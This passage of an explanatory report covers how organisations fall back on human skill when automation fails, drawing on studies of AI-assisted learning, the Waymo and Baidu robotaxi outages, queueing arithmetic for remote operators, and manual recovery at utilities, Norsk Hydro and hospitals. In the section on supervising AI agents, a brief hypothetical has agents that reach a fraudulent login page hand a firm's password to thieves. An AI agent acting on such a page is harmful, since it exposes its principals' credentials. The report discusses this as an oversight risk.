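| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

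The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could reach three by asking the AI, so more weak participants stayed in that group. The second experiment used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

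Skipping explains only part of the lower scores. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the control group. If the AI users had skipped no more often than the control group and kept the same accuracy, they would have solved about 63% of all problems instead of 57%, closing 6 points of the 17-point gap. By the same calculation, skipping also accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap in the other two experiments. The rest may be because the AI users put less effort into the problems they attempted, or because they had learned less than the control group, who had just worked through a dozen problems by hand.

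How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had scored about the same on the pretest. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

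It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to an outage at work. The assistant vanished in the middle of the task, as it would in an outage. But the participants earned the same no matter how many problems they solved, and they were told there was no penalty for wrong answers. A nurse or a payments clerk has much better reasons to keep trying. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so their results do not show whether the effect lasts for an hour or a month.

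### Learning with AI

Students who practise with AI can look as if they are learning much faster than they are. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. It took up four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an assistant much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version with instructions meant to protect learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the ordinary assistant improved practice performance by 48% and the protective one by 127%, but that on a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The protective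 version largely avoided this harm. PsyPost reported that students who had learned less did not notice it.

Professionals can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The AI users averaged 50% and the hand coders 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. A gap of that size (d = 0.74) means the average AI user did worse than about three-quarters of the hand coders. The AI users did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant.

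The largest difference was in finding errors in code. The hand coders had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them without help. This result is a concern for anyone relying on people to take over from a failed AI system.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
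| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so the ranking is only suggestive, but it does show that people can use AI and still learn. The four who had the AI write everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked it about concepts.

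In this study's early trials, between 25% and 35% of the people recruited through one online platform and told to work without AI used it anyway. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked their control group not to use AI, so some of the "unaided" scores may reflect AI use.

Newer studies mostly find that AI's effect on skills depends on whether it replaces the learner's own thinking. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and those who made more independent effort improved more. Predictions based on people's results with AI also overestimated how well they would do alone. A manager who judges her staff by their AI-assisted work is likely to overestimate them in the same way.

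In one randomised study, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that giving university students an AI assistant raised their scores on a later test without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, puts the gain at 0.27 standard deviations among 211 students, enough to lift an average student to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The students spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching for information. But those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains in essay quality when they no longer had it.

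The review also describes a study by Fan and colleagues of 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested AI tutoring in maths practice. The most encouraging results on later tests came when the tutor was part of a programme that required students to master each exercise, and even those gains were only marginally significant.

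These experiments lasted from minutes to a few sessions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records more strongly suggested that AI was replacing their own practice improved more slowly, though the study is observational and they might have improved slowly without AI as well. The pattern did not hold for users linked to teams for two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Such contests may select people who have used AI to learn, since somebody who only had it solve problems would struggle to qualify. Most workplaces have no such contest, and a firm that never tests people without AI cannot easily tell which of them use it to learn and which only have it do their work.

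### Ten years of turnover

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its employees ever gets worse at anything. Suppose that a firm hands a task to AI, that 10% of its staff leave each year, and that every replacement learns the job only with AI. If everybody is equally likely to leave, 90% of the people who have done the task by hand remain after one year, and 90% of those remain after two. With a yearly turnover of *t*, the share of staff who have ever done the task unaided after *n* years is

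(1 − *t*)ⁿ.

For 10% turnover and ten years this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The share falls below half in the seventh year.

| Yearly turnover | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Some staff are more likely to leave than others. If half the jobs turn over at 2% a year and the other half at 18%, the average is still 10%, but after ten years 48% of the staff will have done the task by hand, because most of the veterans in the stable jobs stay. The share will fall faster if the firm offers early retirement to its longest-serving people. It will fall more slowly if the firm can hire people who learned to do the task by hand elsewhere, but that becomes difficult once its competitors have also stopped teaching it.

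The formula also counts everybody who has ever done the task, including someone who last did it nine years ago. If half of the remaining veterans have lost the skill, only about 17% of the staff could take over. Regular practice by hand could slow that loss, but it would raise the 35% only if it included the newcomers.

Studies that follow the same people over time, as the colonoscopy studies do, cannot detect this kind of loss, and recent outages cannot reveal it either. A firm that stopped teaching a task by hand at the start of 2024 would, at 10% turnover, still have about 73% of its veterans at the end of 2026. It could get through an outage today comfortably and conclude that its people are a reliable fallback. But by the end of 2033, about one in nine five-person shifts would have nobody who had ever done the task without AI, if staff were assigned to shifts at random.

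## What happens when many machines ask for human help at once?

Even a shift made up entirely of skilled people can be too small to handle the work that machines return to it. The best evidence comes from robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, because their failures happen in public and the companies that run them have to answer to regulators.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, employs remote operators who answer specific requests from the cars' software, which can reject their advice. The operators don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number on duty worldwide at about 70 for 3,000 vehicles, or one operator for every 43. That ratio can work as long as few cars need help in the same minute.

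### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes the car also sends a request to a remote operator to confirm that crossing is safe, and waits for a reply.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The city responded two weeks later with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also drew on fire and emergency-call records. The table combines the two filings with the mayor's text messages, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit's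 *CA* (2026) reprinted.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights are dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble crossing |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| about 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| about 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
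| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo on the way, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a blocked fire engine |
| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city's reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |
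| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that "all locations are clear" |

Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, but this did not clear the streets at once. Cars already waiting for an answer still needed one, and cars returning to a depot presumably met more dark traffic lights.

Meanwhile, people trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city's emergency operators handled 3,978 calls that day, compared with 2,785 on an average day. Seven reports described Waymos blocking public transport, in one case delaying a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city thinks these figures are too low because its staff put their work ahead of keeping records. Its emergency chief,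 Mary Ellen Carroll, later complained that police and fire crews were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

According to the filings, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, an average of nearly two for each of the 829 cars. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a county agency's summary of a March hearing, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to fetch the car.

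Waymo objected to using the 1,593 stops to measure its effect on traffic. The regulator's definition covers cars that cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo argued that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed any. Some cars may just have been stuck behind other vehicles or at a busy merge. This is a fair objection to the total. The number of stops on an ordinary Saturday would show how much it matters, but Waymo keeps its regular stop data confidential. The city's count of separate reports of trouble with driverless cars is a rough substitute. There were 42 between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. People may complain more readily during a blackout, but that probably doesn't explain a sevenfold rise.

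The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if every stop of two minutes or more happened at one of these signals, the cars crossed more than three-quarters of them without such a stop. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not the cars' software. The company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once.

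### How the backlog grows

At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars in operation, and it has not published how many requests arrived that evening or how long each one took. The numbers below are therefore invented, except for the fleet of 829. The assumed 70 operators match Waymo's later worldwide figure, but nobody outside the company knows how many were available to San Francisco.

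Suppose that 70 operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can clear 140 a minute. If independent requests arrive at 126 a minute, or 90% of capacity, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one second. At 160 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 14 minutes, 280 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait two minutes. A manager who watches only waiting times will get very little warning, because a 27% rise in demand is enough to turn a wait that nobody would notice into one long enough to count as a stop under California's definition.

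This calculation cannot hold for long, because as more cars wait, fewer are left driving and able to send new requests. By 5:55 pm, after 55 minutes, the calculated backlog would be 1,100 requests, but 829 cars can have at most 829 requests waiting if each car sends one at a time.

To correct for this, let *N* be the number of cars and *c* the number of requests that the operators clear in a minute. Each car drives for an average time *T* before it needs help, waits for a time *W*, and then gets help for a time *s*. When the operators are always busy, *c* cars finish this cycle every minute, so *N* = *c*(*T* + *W* + *s*), which gives

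*W* = *N*/*c* − *T* − *s*.

With 829 cars, 140 requests a minute and half a minute of help per request, the wait *W* is 5.4 minutes minus *T*. If *T* is longer than 5.4 minutes, the operators can keep up and there is hardly any wait.

| Driving time between requests | Requests a minute if all cars are driving | Wait for an operator | Cars waiting or getting help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 83 | almost none | 39 |
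| 5.2 min | 160 | 14 s | 104 |
| 3.4 min | 242 | 2 min | 350 |
| 2 min | 415 | 3 min 25 s | 549 |
| 1 min | 829 | 4 min 25 s | 689 |

The correction makes a large difference. If demand starts at 160 requests a minute, the wait levels off at about 14 seconds. Demand has to start at 242 a minute for the wait to reach two minutes. But the wait stays limited only because so many cars have stopped, and in the last row more than four-fifths of the fleet is standing still.

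By the same formula, when the wait is two minutes, 280 cars are in the queue and another 70 are getting help. If Waymo withdrew 280 cars, about a third of the fleet, the wait would disappear. This supports Koopman's view that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble, provided they could park without crossing more dark junctions.

### When stopped cars hold up others

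In the corrected queue, no wait exceeds five and a half minutes, but the ambulance lost 40 minutes. One possible reason is that the operators were also serving other cities, which would leave fewer than 70 for San Francisco. Some cars also needed a person to come and move them, which takes much longer than answering a question. The stopped cars probably also caused other cars to stop.

A car stopped at a junction forces other vehicles to go round it, and the resulting confusion can make the next robotaxi ask for help sooner. In the example, if the average driving time between requests falls from 5.2 minutes to 4, the wait for help rises from 14 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds and the number of stopped cars rises from 104 to 269, which makes the congestion worse. Congestion also reduces requests, because a car in a jam reaches fewer dark traffic lights per minute. The published figures do not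 show which effect was stronger, though Waymo listed congestion among the causes of its stops.

Slower answers can cause even longer delays. An operator needs more time to understand a jammed junction than an empty one. If each answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the team clears only 70 requests a minute, and the wait grows from 14 seconds to 5 minutes 40 seconds, even though the cars need help no more often than before.

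The order in which operators answer requests also affects delays. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, an operator may answer a car at the back that cannot move until the car in front does. By the time the way is clear, the answer may be out of date and the car may have to ask again. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith reported seeing poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suggested that they could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He was speculating, and wrote before Waymo confirmed that it had had a backlog.

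### What Waymo changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and reported that they worked well in smaller outages. A small fleet sends few requests even when every traffic light in the district is dark. Waymo kept the checks as its fleet grew, and eventually one blackout could produce more requests than its operators could answer.

After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. Its director of product management told the March hearing that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also set up a system to handle the most urgent problems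 first and given its hotline staff more training, according to SFCTA.

Marking the region is the best of these changes, because one human decision replaces hundreds of nearly identical ones. Getting the same result by hiring more operators would cost much more. In the invented example, answering every request promptly would take at least 106 operators in the case where the wait is now two minutes, and at least 276 in the last row of the table. Most of the extra operators would be idle on an ordinary day.

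The change also removes a human check just when the junctions are most chaotic. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams without that check. The 7,000 crossings partly support him, though operators confirmed an unknown number of them. The human check is also fallible. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator.

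A more serious limitation is that the main fixes are for dark traffic lights. The new alert, as Waymo described it, also counts requests about those. Koopman worried about an earthquake, after which cars might meet blocked roads and send different kinds of requests. Answering those requests in the right order and suspending the service early would still help, but no single message to the fleet could answer them all. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans for such events, but Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues for it to address.

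### Wuhan

In Wuhan, in central China, the failure began on the company's side. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports that robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

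Passengers who called for help got very different results. One pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up each time, and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), another passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, that passenger pressed the button, got through within seconds and was told there was a network fault.

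Police made the only official finding, a preliminary one, that a system failure stopped the cars and nobody was hurt. A city transport official promised in April that the results of the investigation would be public, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as a programmed safety response. This fits what customer service told the passenger, but the article gives no source for it. Until somebody publishes the cause, other companies cannot easily check whether their fleets have the same weakness.

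If that account is right, ten times as many remote operators would have made no difference, because they had lost their connection to the cars. Somebody had to go to the cars instead. If, hypothetically, ten crews each needed 20 minutes to reach and move a car, they would take three hours and 20 minutes to clear 100 cars. In San Francisco, where most of the cars could still receive answers, nearly all the stops ended without anyone going to the car.

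The two cases also show that stopping is a poor fallback when a whole fleet does it. A driverless car that cannot continue should reach a safe state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Several American companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull off the road if they lose contact with remote staff. In Wuhan, cars stopped in the middle of the road. Smith has been pushing for four years for a minimum standard for this condition. If a car waits for help by pausing in a traffic lane in a way a human driver would not, he says, it arguably doesn't count as a car that needs no human fallback.

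Chinese regulators reacted much more strongly than California's. Waymo resumed most of its service the day after the blackout, but Apollo Go stopped taking passengers in Wuhan for about four months. Three national agencies told local governments to review their robotaxi operations, and the authorities stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The review ended in late June and licensing gradually resumed (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). By August, people could again order an Apollo Go car in some of Wuhan's outer districts.

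In August China also published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect in July 2027. It specifies when and how a car must carry out its minimum-risk response (Chi, 2026, *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*). The version that went forward for approval in June required a car to handle the situation by itself if its connection was unstable or remote help failed, according to 凤凰网. That rule seems to address what may have gone wrong in Wuhan, though the standard isn't simply a reaction to Wuhan, since a voluntary version dates from September 2024.

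### Staffing for an average day

Managers usually set staffing levels by estimating how much help the machines need on average and adding a margin for busy moments. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) describes a standard method for choosing the number of remote supervisors for driverless cars. The method assumes that requests arrive independently and is used to find the smallest team that keeps the chance of everyone being busy below a chosen limit.

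Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time. On average ten need help at once, and if they run into trouble independently, 20 operators will be enough more than 99% of the time. A fleet of 10,000 such cars needs 100 operators on average, and about 130 will be enough just as often. The larger fleet needs only one operator for every 77 cars, compared with one for every 50 in the smaller fleet, because random ups and downs partly cancel out when there are more cars.

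If a blackout makes a tenth of all the cars need help at once, the small fleet has 100 requests for 20 operators, or five each. The large fleet has 1,000 requests for 130 operators, or nearly eight each. As the company grows, it needs fewer operators per car on ordinary days, so each operator has more requests to handle when many cars need help together.

The standard deviation of the number of cars that need help shows the same thing. If each of *N* cars needs help a share *p* of the time, and the correlation between any two is ρ, it is

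√(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)).

The last bracket also appeared in the formula for the effective number of forecasters. With independent cars, the standard deviation is about 3 for the small fleet and 10 for the large one. A correlation of only 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two cars, raises these to about 10 and 100. With that correlation, the margin of 30 operators that was generous for the large fleet is less than a third of a standard deviation. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models remote support for driverless vehicles more realistically, as a queue in which requests arrive in groups.

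*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every car were driverless. The estimate assumes that each car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But if an emergency order stopped automated cars across a large area, operators could receive 147,000 requests at once. Even with all 19,072 operators on duty together, the last car would wait 35 minutes.

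The rate of one request in 397 hours comes from Waymo's Californian cars in 2018 and is probably too high for today's cars. But better cars would not close the gap, because the company would employ fewer operators if its cars needed less help on an average day, while the emergency order would stop just as many cars. Bainbridge saw a similar problem with training: the operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice.

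Outsiders cannot calculate how large the gap is today. Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say.

### People who supervise AI agents

The same arithmetic applies in an office where people approve the work of AI agents. Suppose ten employees supervise 300 agents that process invoices. Each agent needs approval once an hour on average, and each approval takes a minute. The approvals take 300 minutes of work an hour, and the employees have 600 minutes between them, so a manager might reasonably cut the team to six.

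Then a widely used payment site changes its login page, and all 300 agents ask for help within a few minutes. At one minute per answer, ten people would need half an hour to answer them all, and six would need 50 minutes. If each answer takes five minutes because the employee first has to find out what the agent has already done, ten people would need two and a half hours, and six would need more than four.

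These agents are probably even less likely than cars to fail independently. Robotaxis at least drive on different streets, but 300 copies of one agent use the same model, software and instructions, so they are likely to get stuck on the same cases. An outage of a shared service could also stop them all at once.

A car stopped at a junction needs help sooner than most invoices do. How long each task can safely wait therefore matters as much as how many requests a person can answer. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control of automated vehicles at road works, similarly found that one operator could handle several requests in parallel within certain limits, which depended on how long the vehicles could go without attention and how many missed requests were acceptable. The study's operators were alert and rested, unlike people in the third hour of an outage.

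If all 300 agents have the same question, one answer can serve them all, as Waymo's regional marking does for dark traffic lights. But the employee has to be sure that the questions are the same. For example, 290 agents might have reached the new login page and the other ten a fraudulent copy. If she approves all the requests together, those ten will give the firm's password to thieves.

An employee with 30 requests waiting may also start approving them without reading them. This would be harder to notice than Waymo's backlog, which anyone in the street could see, because a team that approves every request in five seconds responds quickly and has no backlog.

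A firm can check its own records for signs that its agents' requests are not independent. If they are independent and the workload is steady, the variance of requests per minute should be about equal to the mean, so a team that gets five a minute on average should see a variance of about five. A variance of 50 would mean that requests come in clusters and that the usual staffing methods will recommend too few people. A low variance is weaker evidence, because the records cannot include a kind of surge that has not happened yet. Even on the day of the blackout, Waymo's cars crossed dark junctions for about five hours before the requests became too many to answer.

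## Can an organisation go back to working by hand?

Waymo could suspend its taxi service during the San Francisco blackout because its passengers had other ways to get home. A hospital or a power company has to keep operating, so its staff must do the work by hand when its machines fail.

To go back to working by hand, an organisation needs enough people who know the work. They need current information, such as which patients are in the building and what medicine each has had, and written procedures for steps they may not have used in years. They also need equipment with physical controls, such as a circuit breaker with a handle. Some work, such as radiotherapy, can't be done by hand at all. Because people working by hand rarely get through the normal amount of work, somebody must have the authority to drop less urgent tasks. Having plenty of one of these seldom makes up for lacking another,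 so extra workers are of little use to a factory that doesn't know what its customers ordered.

The best-documented cases involve cyberattacks and faults in ordinary computer systems, which mostly stored information and passed on commands. An AI agent also decides what to do, so its work is probably harder to take back.

### Ukraine, December 2015

At 3:30 pm on 23 December 2015, workers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors watched cursors move across their screens as attackers shut down substations, according to *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016). The attackers had stolen passwords and were operating the controls remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government account that draws on interviews with the companies' staff.

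The attackers also tried to delay the recovery. They wiped computers, cut the backup power to a control centre and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. They corrupted the devices that pass commands to the substations, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by E-ISAC, an electricity-industry security centre, and SANS, a security training institute. With those devices disabled, the control rooms could not have closed the breakers remotely even with new computers.

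Field staff went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and everybody had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS. The distributors' systems were automated enough for an intruder to open the breakers remotely, but the distributors had kept the manual controls and people who could use them. SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks this way. Closing a breaker is also a short, well-defined action that people can easily take over, while much of what AI agents do is longer and less clearly defined.

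Normal working took far longer to return than the electricity did. CISA reported two months later that all three companies were still operating under constraints. Sobczak and Behr found that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks. In that time they presumably needed more people in the field and would have taken longer to find any new fault. They were also lucky that the weather was unusually mild for December.

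### Ohio, August 2003

The Ukrainian operators could see that they had lost control. In its final report (2004) on the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, the US-Canadian task force explained that the operators who should have stepped in beforehand did not know that anything was wrong.

At 2:14 pm the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working without warning. The operators relied on it to tell them when a line failed, so they assumed that no alarm meant no failure. At 2:32 a neighbouring company rang about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's staff had seen no alarm for it. The company's computer staff restarted a failed server at about 3:08 but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched trees and failed. The operators realised that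 their alarms were broken at about the time the third line failed. Shortly after 4:05 another line failed, the network began to collapse, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

The task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last failure could have prevented the blackout. This was about a fortieth of the demand that eventually lost power. But cutting off a city's electricity is drastic, and nobody would do it while believing the network was healthy.

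Manual working therefore also requires people to know that it has begun. Bainbridge argued that somebody has to notice when the alarms themselves fail, and at FirstEnergy nobody in the control room did for almost an hour and a half. A failure like this is easy to miss because it is harmless at first. SANS pointed out that a power network can lose its computer supervision without an outage, since electricity keeps flowing until something changes. An AI system that flags suspicious payments could fail unnoticed in the same way, because staff would see few or no alerts, much as they would on a quiet day.

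### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. After two hours, a worker in Hungary realised what was happening and followed a scripted procedure to take the entire network offline, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. The company refused to pay, and its staff switched to pen and paper.

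A week later, most of the company was running at normal capacity. Most of the plants that press aluminium into shapes such as window frames were at 70% to 80%, but one unit, Building Systems, had almost stopped, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019). Two days later, these plants were at 80% to 85% and Building Systems was at 40% to 50%, according to the company's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019). The attack did not affect the company's hydropower plants. Norwegian rules require them to keep their systems separate from the company's other computers, as the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* explains.

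The pressing plants mainly lacked information. Most of their machines could still work because they did not run directly on the company's network, but the staff could not see any orders. Technicians at the plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, had more than 50,000 shaping tools and, without the orders, did not know which to use. The plant asked customers to text their orders to employees, bought nearly all the printers and paper at a local shop, and sent its salespeople onto the factory floor to carry the printouts, BloombergQuint reported.

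One Norsk Hydro plant, at Lichtervelde in Belgium, was almost unaffected. Its sales manager distrusted the computer system, so every Monday morning he printed all the orders and put them in a ring binder. This is a single anecdote from the company's head of communications, Halvor Molland, but it is persuasive because other plants had to search their wastepaper baskets for printouts that week. The manager was also lucky that the attack came on a Tuesday, when his binder was a day old. By Friday it would have been missing most of the week's new orders.

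Some plants also lacked manual controls and people who could use them. Molland told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that the company had removed "a few too many buttons", and that no current employee had ever run certain machines by hand. Retired workers came back to help, though accounts differ on how much they did. Molland said they knew how to control the machines manually, while BloombergQuint described pensioners near the plant at Magnor, in Norway, printing and sorting orders. Headlines credited them with saving the company, but Molland would not go that far. A company that relies on its pensioners has fewer of them to call on each year.

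Norsk Hydro had detailed plans for a cyberattack and had practised them, but not for one this large. Staff wrote the first warning notice by hand because nobody could use a printer. The plant at Magnor lost the software for its production line and got a copy on a flash drive from a similar plant in Denmark, which the attack had not affected. If every plant had lost that software, Magnor would have had nowhere to get a copy. The attack cost about 800 million Norwegian kroner, according to Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro*.

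### Hospitals without their records

Three Swedish emergency departments lost their electronic records for 96 hours in November 2017, when a planned update went wrong. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) compared those hours with the normal days around them. All three departments wrote their medical notes on paper but differed in how they tracked patients.

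| Department | Way of tracking patients | Extra staff | Median stay, normally | Median stay, without records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Spreadsheet | A full extra team | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Norrköping | None | One junior doctor, daytime | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor to sort arrivals, daytime | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |

The department with no way of tracking its patients had by far the largest delay, which again suggests that current information matters most. But three departments are too few to prove it, and they differed in other ways. Motala's is so small that staff can see most of it at a glance, and Linköping had more extra people. Motala kept its patients moving, but the share of its staff's workload ratings in the high range rose from 23% to 41%. Norrköping did not measure workload because the breakdown left nobody free to do it.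 All three had known for over a month that the update was coming, so a complete surprise might have caused longer delays.

Norrköping's figures show 1.59 patients per bed while its records were unavailable, compared with 0.71 normally, although no more patients than usual were arriving. The average number of patients present should equal the number arriving per hour multiplied by their average stay. With 29 beds and 409 visits in 96 hours, this crowding implies an average stay of nearly 11 hours, more than twice the median. Either a minority of patients waited extremely long, or staff noted many departures late. Wretborn and colleagues warn that copying the paper times into the computer afterwards may have introduced errors.

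Working on paper can also cause mistakes in treatment. After an unplanned computer failure in a London critical care unit, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues compared the paper drug charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions (*A review of prescribing & administration errors*, 2019). They found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, even though pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts. They did not count the unit's errors when its computers were working, so the added risk is unknown. In surgery, the measured delays are modest. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a comparison in which patients spent 10% longer in the operating room when the records were down and 4% longer in hospital afterwards.

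Hospitals can also reduce their load by treating fewer people, but somebody else may have to treat the patients they turn away. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the 2017 ransomware attack, but total activity across the health service did not change significantly. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments next to a hospital group that was under attack for a month. Visits to the two departments rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during it. Patients waited longer, and more left without seeing a doctor. The two departments could hardly have taken the extra patients if they had lost their own systems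 too.

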